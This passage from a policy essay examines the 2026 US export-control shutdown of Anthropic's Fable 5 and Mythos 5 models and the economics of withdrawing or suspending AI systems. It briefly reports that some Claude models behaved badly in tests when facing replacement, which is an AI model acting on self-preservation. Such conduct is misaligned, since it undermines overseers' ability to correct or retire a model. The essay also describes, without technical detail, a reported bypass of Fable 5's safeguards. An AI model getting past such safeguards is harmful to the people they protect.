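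The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to the models, inside or outside the United States. It did not forbid Americans to use them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

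Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* repeats a Politico report that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to get the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). His letter, which Axios saw and reported on in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back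 first, though only for users the government had chosen. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, help write standards for later ones, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also promised officials expanded access to its most advanced models before release, quick notice of significant bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

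### The government's case

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who used to run the White House's AI policy, gave the fullest public defence of the order. Asianet Newsable's *US Blocks Anthropic AI Models; Company Disables Fable 5, Mythos* reports him as saying that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, and said he could not see how a way past the safeguards on such a model could be minor. He said the administration had issued the order reluctantly, and he hoped Fable 5 would return as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

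Much of the case for the order is persuasive. Fable 5's safeguards separated a public product from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. If one team had got past them within days of the launch, others might too, and officials could not tell that afternoon how much further someone else might get. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) makes the general point that a dangerous capability cannot be taken back once it has spread, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late. For example, an attacker who had used Fable 5 to find a flaw in June would still have known about it after a shutdown in July.

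Officials also doubted that Anthropic was keeping track of who had Mythos. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, the administration had approved 111 organisations for early access and then learned that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off the firm's access and had not withheld the firm's name. But officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency were already pressing for export controls, and some in the administration had begun to consider them weeks before Fable 5 came out.

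Officials thought Anthropic's behaviour on the day made things worse. They asked for technical experts on Friday morning, and the experts arrived in Washington on Sunday night, though Anthropic says its staff met virtually with officials in the meantime. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the weakness.

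The outcome partly supports the government's decision, since Fable 5 returned within three weeks with a better safeguard against the reported technique. It is less clear how much of that required a shutdown, because a company that learns of a weakness in its safeguards has its own reasons to fix it.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's account of the evidence needs some caution, because the company had a lot of money at stake and was already suing the government over a separate dispute with the Pentagon. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the bypass had exposed a few minor, known software flaws. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide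 range of harmful abilities. Anthropic doubted that any company could block every narrower technique, and argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to remove a model, no company could launch an advanced model.

Anthropic also tested other models and reported that several less capable ones could find the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers could still use other models to do nearly all of what the report had shown after Fable 5 was removed.

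Some people outside the company agreed. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* later reported more than 100 signatories. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which would be awkward for the department if true.

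Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The letter gave no details of the danger, and the company knew of no published standard that it had failed to meet. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the order was linked to earlier disputes, but outsiders will find it very hard to judge whether he was right without a standard that applies to every company.

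### Narrow and broad risks

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare Fable 5 with. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, which considers what a model adds to the tools attackers already have, from a capability-based approach, which treats a dangerous ability as enough reason for control even if other models share it. Anthropic's tests of rival models matter only under the incremental-risk approach. That approach is generally better for deciding on a withdrawal, because withdrawing a model protects people only from the danger it adds.

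Even on this approach, the rival models don't settle the matter, because they could match what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5 but not everything the underlying model could do. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The strength of the government's case therefore depends on how likely someone was to turn a narrow bypass into a broad one. The thousands of hours of testing suggest this was unlikely in the short run, but the possible harm was large enough that officials could reasonably worry about a small probability.

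This reasoning does not explain the order against Mythos 5. The Amazon report was about Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners without most of those safeguards. The case for stopping Mythos 5 had to depend on who the partners were. If officials distrusted some of them, they could have asked Anthropic to cut off only those partners, as it had already done with the Korean company.

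### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using that regulation to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

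A more basic difficulty is that a hosted model never leaves the country, because the user only sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back. The department also relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question does not release controlled technology, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the department took a similar view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

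The government could reply that access may pass on part of the technology after all, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay responds that the rules on deemed exports exclude ordinary finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work back from them to the source code. Rozenshtein considers a different theory, that an answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed for a cyberattack. This seems to fit the law better, but it supports controlling dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

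Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was very shaky. No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms that it dropped the case once access returned.

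In July, Under-Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. As S&P Global (2026) reports, the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval. He also said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

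Four members of the House, two from each party, had already raised a related point in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They pointed to a provision that requires interagency consultation and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler may be right about "is informed" letters in general, but this one also relied on the department's powers over emerging technologies. The members also asked whether Anthropic had been given the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls.

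An emergency can justify acting before consulting other agencies. But a company whose drug is suspended in an emergency gets an expedited hearing, whereas Anthropic had only private negotiations, with no fixed date for a decision and no published test to pass.

### A power to remove without a power to refuse

The government was in almost the opposite position to drug regulators, who can easily refuse a product but have to work hard to withdraw it. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Companies could offer the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a model to other partners. By its own terms, this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Irish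 Times reports that the administration had had access to Mythos for several weeks and did not prevent the launch.

The launch did not give the government a new power. The executive order left agencies' existing authority intact. If the Commerce Department could lawfully send its letter on 12 June, it could presumably have sent the same letter on 8 June. It had no express power to refuse a launch, and its authority to withdraw a hosted model was no clearer. The Amazon report made officials more willing to test the limits of an old law.

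People also disagree about whether the government had approved Fable 5. A source told Axios that it had, according to Demir, and the think tank CEPA describes the model as reviewed and cleared. Officials complained that Anthropic had ignored the new review process, although that process did not exist yet. When the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In effect, the company had gone through a licensing process that the executive order had declined to create. If officials had approved the model in early June, they later reopened their own decision, and new evidence is a good reason to do that.

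### Whether the evidence would have justified a delay

If Amazon's report had reached the government on 8 June, the day before the launch, officials could have asked Anthropic to wait two or three weeks while it trained a better classifier, and few people would have called this extreme. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought a functioning administration would simply have requested more tests or safeguards before release, according to Japan Today. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later in June the government did ask OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

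Under the equivalence test, anyone who would have accepted that delay but rejects a suspension on the same evidence should explain what relevant difference the launch made. Anthropic's main argument is consistent in this respect. It warned that the government's standard would halt all new launches, so it was objecting to the standard for withholding models as well as for withdrawing them. Its complaint that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" is different, because it relies on the model already being in use.

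The evidence probably justified some kind of temporary stop, since a short delay would have done little harm. It is much less clear that it justified a 90-minute deadline and the loss of the whole model. The eventual remedy was an extra safeguard, and Anthropic now sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic might have been able to send a much wider range of security-related requests there for three weeks and let people keep using Fable 5 for everything else. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, which weakens the reply the government could make, that it asked for a fix and Anthropic refused.

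### What three days of use could change

Legion's lawsuit made the strongest claim of reliance on the model. Its complaint called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company also said that each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. This is hard to believe after three days. Legion may well have built its plans around the model, but it had managed without it the week before, and Anthropic's other models were still available.

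Michael Semick, a Seattle entrepreneur who was using Fable 5 to build marketing software, gave a more believable account of the loss, telling The Spokesman-Review that it would slow his business but not stop it. Three days is long enough to begin a project with a new tool, but far too short for people to lose the skills they used before. The nurses in the first hospital are in a very different position because they have worked with their triage tool for a year.

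This counts in the government's favour. If a new model may be dangerous, withdrawing it is least disruptive just after launch, before users have come to depend on it. A procedure as slow as the one for Makena would have given them years to do so.

The suddenness of the shutdown did more damage than the loss of habits formed over three days. Bracy quotes the British MP Al Carns, who said that researchers had been studying the model and hospitals piloting it when a foreign government switched it off. A lawyer in the same article advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable. That advice applies to every hosted American model, including those that people have used for years. Blocking the launch without explanation would also have worried businesses, but it would not have shown them that a tool could disappear in the middle of a working day.

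### Bills and rules since June

Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary framework. That threat makes the framework voluntary only in a limited sense, and several members of Congress have proposed replacing it with explicit powers. In July, Jay Obernolte, one of the four members who had questioned the order, introduced the Frontier Act with Lori Trahan. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in cases of "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Ted Lieu, another of the four, co-sponsored a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).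 By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that Anthropic has been promoting. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The same threshold would apply to blocking a model's release and to blocking its use, which is broadly in line with the equivalence thesis. The threshold is so high that the June evidence, as Anthropic describes it, would have fallen far short. Anthropic sells such models, so it has an obvious interest in a high threshold. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable"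 but weaker than the Frontier Act. As of mid-October, Congress had not passed any federal AI law.

Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has restricted foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside export law. The same rule removed the one listed control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Because the rule concerns chips, it does not settle whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The department could send another AI company a letter like the one Anthropic received, and that company would have to decide within hours whether to obey an order that no court has tested.

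## How reversibility changes the decision

Fable 5 came back less than three weeks after its shutdown because Anthropic still had the model and customers still wanted it. If the government had ordered the company to destroy the weights, a mistaken shutdown would have been permanent. People can reasonably ask for less evidence before making a decision they can reverse, because a mistake then does less harm. With an AI system, though, someone might want to reverse the harm it has done, its deployment, or its withdrawal, and one of these may be easy to reverse while another is impossible.

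### Harm, deployment and withdrawal

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs in only one direction, and that the idea of irreversibility remains poorly defined. The practical question is how much of the damage someone can repair. If Rotterdam wrongly cut a person's benefits after its model selected them, the city could repay the money but not make up for the months of worry. If a triage tool leaves someone with a heart attack in the waiting room and they die, no repair is possible. Some irreversible harms happen too fast for a withdrawal to help. *Metis AI* (2026) gives the example of a $500 million algorithmic trade that takes a single keystroke, and switching off the trading system a minute later would not bring the money back.

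Openly released weights are the clearest example of a deployment that nobody can undo. Even if hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face delete a model, determined people can still find copies elsewhere, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off abusers, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The company loses all of these powers over downloaded copies.

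But this loss of control also protects users from a mistaken withdrawal. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep using it even if the provider retires it or a government letter makes the provider switch off access overnight. Publishing the weights therefore helps users if the maker would later have abandoned a useful model, but it is a bad choice if the model turns out to be dangerous.

A provider can reverse a model's retirement if it has kept the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so that it would not be "irreversibly closing any doors". Its reasons included the interests of users who value a particular model and of researchers who want to study old ones, and, more speculatively, the possible welfare of the models themselves.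 It also cited safety concerns, because in tests some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

Keeping a model's weights is much cheaper than keeping the model in service. Anthropic says the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, and it has not promised to keep old models available. According to its *Model deprecations* page, it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 after two months' notice, and requests to retired models now return an error message. The one notable exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026 but still offers to all paying subscribers, and to software developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

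Anthropic can reverse a retirement, but that would not undo the effects on its customers. If it brought Sonnet 4.5 back in two years, businesses would already have rebuilt their software around something else. OpenAI's quick restoration of GPT-4o in 2025 was easier because users had not had time to adapt to its absence. Deleting a model's weights makes its withdrawal permanent, which is one reason to decide on deletion separately and later, when there is more evidence.

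### The threshold gap

Even a reversible decision usually takes money or effort to reverse, so it can be right to keep a system that it would have been wrong to adopt.

Suppose a hospital expects to use the triage tool for 24 months. Let *b* be the tool's net benefit per month, which is negative if the tool does more harm than good. Starting costs 120, mostly for installation and training. Stopping costs 240, because nurses have to relearn to rank patients by themselves, and some patients wait longer in the meantime.

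The second hospital, which doesn't have the tool, should start using it only if the benefit over 24 months exceeds the cost of starting:

24 × *b* > 120, so *b* > 5

The first hospital, which does have it, should stop only if keeping the tool would do more damage than stopping would:

24 × *b* < −240, so *b* < −10

Between −10 and 5 lies the threshold gap, where it is right neither to start using the tool nor to stop.

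| Net benefit per month (*b*) | Second hospital | First hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Start | Keep |
| 3 | Do not start | Keep |
| −4 | Do not start | Keep |
| −12 | Do not start | Stop |

In the third row, the first hospital keeps the tool because removing it would lead to a loss of 240 over the two years, compared with 96 for keeping it. This result is uncomfortable because the tool does slightly more harm than good.

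This is consistent with the equivalence thesis, which only compares cases in which other things are equal. Here the hospitals face different costs. If both costs were zero, both thresholds would be zero, and the hospitals should make the same choice for any value of *b*. The gap therefore comes entirely from the costs of switching, not from the tool already being in use, which makes this a case of conditional nonequivalence.

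Managers could easily abuse this argument. The first hospital has already spent the 120, so that amount shouldn't count in the decision to stop. The 240 should include only losses that stopping would cause, and managers who want to keep the tool have a motive to exaggerate them. It also matters who bears each loss. If most of the 240 is inconvenience for the hospital and most of the harm is missed illness in older patients, simply adding the two together would let the hospital avoid inconvenience by leaving its patients to bear the harm.

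The thresholds also depend on how long the tool will stay in use. If the hospital plans to replace it in six months, stopping early is worthwhile only if *b* is below −40. If the hospital would otherwise keep it for five years, the threshold is −4. A harm small enough to tolerate for a few months can therefore justify removing a system that would otherwise run for years.

### Why uncertainty widens the gap

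So far we have assumed that the hospitals know *b*. If they don't, they often have a reason to wait, which for the first hospital means keeping the tool.

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Avinash Dixit modelled a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. The firm should enter only when the price exceeds its running costs plus the interest on the cost of entry by some margin. It should leave only when the price has fallen well below its running costs. Between those two prices, the firm should stay where it is, whether in the market or out of it. Dixit found that the gap between the two prices was significant even when the costs of entering and leaving were small.

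Suppose the first hospital's best estimate of *b* is −12. If it were sure of this figure, it should remove the tool, because keeping it would lead to a loss of 288 and removing it to a loss of 240. But suppose an audit due in a month will show that *b* is either 0 or −24, with equal chances. The average is still −12, but the hospital should now wait for the audit. Removing the tool today means a loss of 240, while waiting means a loss of about 12 and then an even chance of losing the 240, for an expected loss of about 132.

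Suppose the second hospital's best estimate of *b* is 6. If it were sure of this, it should start, for a total gain of 24. But suppose it will learn next month from another hospital's results whether *b* is 16 or −4. Starting today still has an expected gain of 24. Waiting has an expected gain of 124, because it gives an even chance of gaining 248 over the remaining 23 months and no loss if the results are bad. Uncertainty therefore raises the second hospital's threshold and lowers the first hospital's.

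This helps explain behaviour that can look like withdrawal aversion. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms stay in business for long periods while losing money, and argues that this can be rational. A hospital that keeps a doubtful tool may be reasoning in the same way, but that reasoning depends on learning something soon. If nobody has arranged an audit, the first hospital has nothing to wait for and, at −12, should stop using the tool.

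The same condition applies to trials of new systems. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, finds that a pilot is valuable because it lets a company learn about the technology before committing to it. It also cites a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that such a choice is a real option only if the possible loss is limited and a meaningful decision will follow. A pilot that nobody would ever end involves no such decision, so it is effectively a deployment.

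### When the harm is irreversible

Dixit's argument favours leaving things as they are because changing them is expensive. But if the harm from an AI system is irreversible, leaving it in use may be the choice that can't be undone.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with the example of a forest that its owner could turn into farmland. The owner knows what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains something valuable, such as useful genetic material. Clearing the forest is irreversible, but an owner who waits may learn more about it and can still clear it next year. A simple comparison of expected values leaves out the benefit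 of being able to decide later, which economists call quasi-option value.

Publishing a model's weights, like clearing the forest, can't be undone. Suppose a company expects publication to bring benefits of 100, but sees a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that would do 700 of damage. Publishing today has an expected value of 100 − 0.1 × 700 = 30, so it seems worthwhile. Now suppose that hosting the model for six months first would reveal any such danger. The delay would reduce the benefit of publication to 80, but the company would publish only if the model proved safe, which has a 90% chance. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 80 = 72, so the option to wait is worth 72 − 30 = 42.

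The OECD chapter stresses that delay gains nothing if it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. This is often untrue of AI, because many faults appear only when large numbers of people use a system. A company that holds back its model for six months may learn very little. Hosting the model gives the company evidence from real use while it can still switch the model off, which is a good reason to release a model in stages.

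Developers can gather some evidence about a model's risks without any public use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before publishing the weights by retraining versions of them for harmful purposes. OpenAI reported that even these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Such tests imitate what a malicious user could do after publication, when OpenAI could no longer respond. The report also warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up. This is a particular problem for open weights, because a company cannot offset the risk of a new model by withdrawing an old one.

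Option value shouldn't be used to justify endless delay. A study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, described in the OECD chapter, found that quasi-option value justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of costs and benefits right. Delay can also do irreversible damage. For example, governments cannot recover money they spend on cutting emissions, but they may also be unable to reverse the warming that happens while they wait.

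The first hospital has the same problem. If it removes the triage tool and the tool turns out to be good, it will have to pay to change back. If it leaves the tool on, some patients may die before the audit is finished. Dixit's argument applies to the expense of changing back, and Arrow and Fisher's applies to the possible deaths. The hospital can't use either argument to decide until it has estimated both the expense and the deaths.

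### When a suspension is worthwhile

Suspending a system seems to be a good compromise, since it stops the possible harm and allows the system to be restored later. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm it is likely to prevent compared with the benefits lost during the suspension.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tool is doing harm costing 500 a week. The tool's benefit is 30 a week, an inquiry would take four weeks, and restarting the tool would cost 40.

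Expected harm avoided = 0.10 × 500 × 4 = 200

Cost of the suspension = 30 × 4 + 40 = 160

The hospital should suspend the tool, even though it is 90% likely to be harmless, because suspension is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 8%. If the chance were 5%, a suspension would prevent a loss of only 100 and cause a loss of 160, so the tool should stay on during the inquiry.

This calculation assumes that investigators can find the answer while the tool is off. The first hospital can study its old records. It could also keep the software running without showing anyone its patient rankings, then compare those rankings with the nurses' decisions. A health agency cannot study a vaccine this way, because it cannot observe the vaccine's effects without vaccinating people.

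A more doubtful assumption is that the tool returns promptly if the inquiry clears it. Each week of delay after clearance loses 30 and avoids no harm. If the tool would have been useful for another 100 weeks, losing it permanently would mean a loss of 3,000. Even a 10% chance that a cleared tool never returns adds about 270 to the expected loss from the suspension (0.9 × 0.1 × 3,000). That raises the total to about 430, more than twice the harm avoided. The likelihood of a return can therefore matter more than everything else in the calculation.

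### Japan's HPV vaccine

Japan's experience with the HPV vaccine shows how badly a temporary measure can go wrong. The vaccine protects against human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer. Japan began subsidising it in 2010, and coverage among girls aged 12 to 16 reached 70–80%, according to *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026). In March 2013, a leading newspaper reported that a girl had difficulty walking and doing mathematics after her vaccination. Reports of pain and uncontrollable movements followed. In May, an official committee found no sign that the vaccine was to blame, but the health ministry suspended its recommendation in June.

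The ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine but did not withdraw it, and girls could still get it at little or no cost. In the hospital, the equivalent would be close to a warning, the mildest measure available. Yet vaccination coverage fell below 1% within a year.

The ministry described the suspension as temporary. *Dynamic changes in Japan's prevalence of abnormal findings in cervical cytology* reports that it was to last until the government could give the public appropriate information about the vaccine, which is a vague condition. In December 2013, the committee concluded that the vaccine had not caused the symptoms and came close to restoring the recommendation, but hostile headlines and pressure from a group representing the girls stopped it. The same thing happened repeatedly over the following years. According to *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension*,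 the ministry announced the end of the suspension in November 2021, and active recommendations resumed in April 2022, almost nine years after they stopped.

By 2024, coverage with at least one dose had recovered to only 39%, about half the earlier level. The government offered catch-up vaccinations to women born between 1997 and 2007, but many of them had missed the best time for the vaccine, which is before someone encounters the virus. Ellingson and colleagues cite modelling that attributes 5,000 additional deaths from cervical cancer to the fall in coverage.

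Savulescu, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *There's no Need to Pause Vaccine Rollouts When There's a Safety Scare*, use Japan as an example of a vaccine programme that may not recover once a government stops it. But some of the collapse in Japan would probably have happened without the suspension. Newspapers had turned against the vaccine before the suspension in June 2013, and similar scares cut coverage from about 95% to 47% in Denmark, from above 85% to 55% in Ireland, and from above 90% to 6% in Colombia.

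The suspension probably did the most damage by delaying the recovery. Denmark and Ireland launched campaigns in 2017 to promote the vaccine, and by 2024 coverage was back to 89% in Denmark and 73% in Ireland. The Japanese government could hardly campaign for a vaccine it had stopped recommending. Each year without a recommendation also gave parents another reason to think something was wrong.

A suspension is therefore not a safe default, though it can be safe when the inquiry is short and people will want the product back. Several European countries resumed AstraZeneca's vaccine soon after suspending it, during a pandemic that made the need for it obvious. A girl who goes without the HPV vaccine, however, notices no difference for decades. AI systems vary in the same way. People who use a chatbot every day notice at once when it disappears and may demand its return, while patients in a waiting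 room will not ask for a triage tool they have never heard of. If the first hospital suspends its tool, the managers are likely to hear more from nurses who distrust it than from patients it would have helped.

The damage can also spread to other products. Pugh and colleagues mention a concern that public debate about AstraZeneca's vaccine had reduced the uptake of flu vaccines in Australia. Nurses who see one AI tool suspended might start to ignore others that work well. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens, so it is only a weak reason to avoid a suspension, but it is a reason to explain one carefully.

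### Collingridge's dilemma

In all these calculations, the cost of stopping was fixed. In reality, it tends to grow while a system is in use, and so does the evidence about what the system does. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting problem in 1980, in a statement quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee the need. By the time the need is clear, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to users, who get used to a technology and build social practices around it.

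The threshold for removing the triage tool falls as removal becomes harder. Suppose that removing it in the first month would cause a loss of only 24, because the nurses still remember how they used to rank patients. With 24 months of use ahead, the hospital should remove the tool if *b* is below −1. A year later, removal would cause a loss of 240, so with 24 months of use still ahead, the threshold is −10. If *b* is −5, the hospital should have removed the tool in the first month but should keep it a year later, although it is just as harmful. The hospital could have avoided most of the harm if it had known *b* at the start, but the evidence took a year to collect.

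The dilemma differs between hosted and open-weight models. A provider can switch off a hosted model as quickly after five years as after three days, so withdrawal gets harder over time only because people and businesses come to rely on the model. With open weights, change is never easy, because the provider loses control on the day of release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

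Governments also face the problem that laws change slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their choice between acting early, with rules that may prove useless or unnecessary, and waiting while serious harm occurs an "evidence dilemma". *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to ease Collingridge's dilemma: keep regulation flexible enough to change as people learn more, or try to predict a technology's effects earlier. Prediction works less well for a system like the triage tool, because the tool's faults depend on how a particular hospital's nurses and patients use it.

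Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, and favoured arrangements that could adapt to new evidence. For a hospital, that partly means collecting the evidence sooner. After two or three months, the first hospital could have compared the tool's rankings with patients' outcomes. The comparison would have rested on fewer cases than a full year's records, but the nurses would not yet have fallen out of practice, so weaker evidence would have been enough to justify switching the tool off.

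## What users lose when an AI system is taken away

If the triage tool were switched off after a year, much of the harm would come from nurses having fallen out of practice. People who lose a chatbot may instead lose hours of work, or something they thought of as a friend. Economists and doctors have measured some of these losses, but nearly all the evidence for others, including the much-publicised distress when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, comes from users' own accounts.

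### Dependence, attachment and lost skill

People with an instrumental dependence rely on a system for work or other tasks. A translator who uses a chatbot for first drafts will work more slowly without it, but another chatbot may do nearly as well. People with a relational attachment are emotionally bonded to a system they treat as a companion, and a substitute that performs just as well may not comfort them. People can also lose a skill because a system has been doing the work for them, and they may not notice until the system is gone.

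Lost skill matters most to the comparison with never having had the system. A translator who goes back to writing first drafts is roughly where they were before the chatbot, unless they have become worse at it. The same is true of the nurses. In an earlier invented example, the triage tool ranked 30 of every 1,000 urgent older patients too low, and nurses working alone used to rank 40 too low. Suppose that after a year with the tool, the nurses would rank 50 too low. Removing it would then harm 20 more patients in every 1,000:

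50 − 30 = (40 − 30) + (50 − 40)

Ten of those 20 would also have been ranked too low if the hospital had never bought the tool. The other ten are harmed only because the hospital used the tool and then stopped.

Grief over a lost AI companion can also leave someone worse off than if they had never used it. But the person may think the relationship was worth the grief, as people often do about human relationships. They can't make that judgment about a skill that faded without their noticing. When a doctor or nurse loses a skill, the loss also harms patients, who may never have known about the AI system.

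### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The best measurements of how much people depend on AI as a tool come from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban four weeks later. Since Italians lost access all at once and people in neighbouring countries kept it, economists could compare how the two groups' work changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. This figure covered only releases of finished software by users who listed an employer or other organisation. These users published a release on about 2.4% of days, so the fall was about 1.2 percentage points.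 Broader measures of their activity showed no significant fall.

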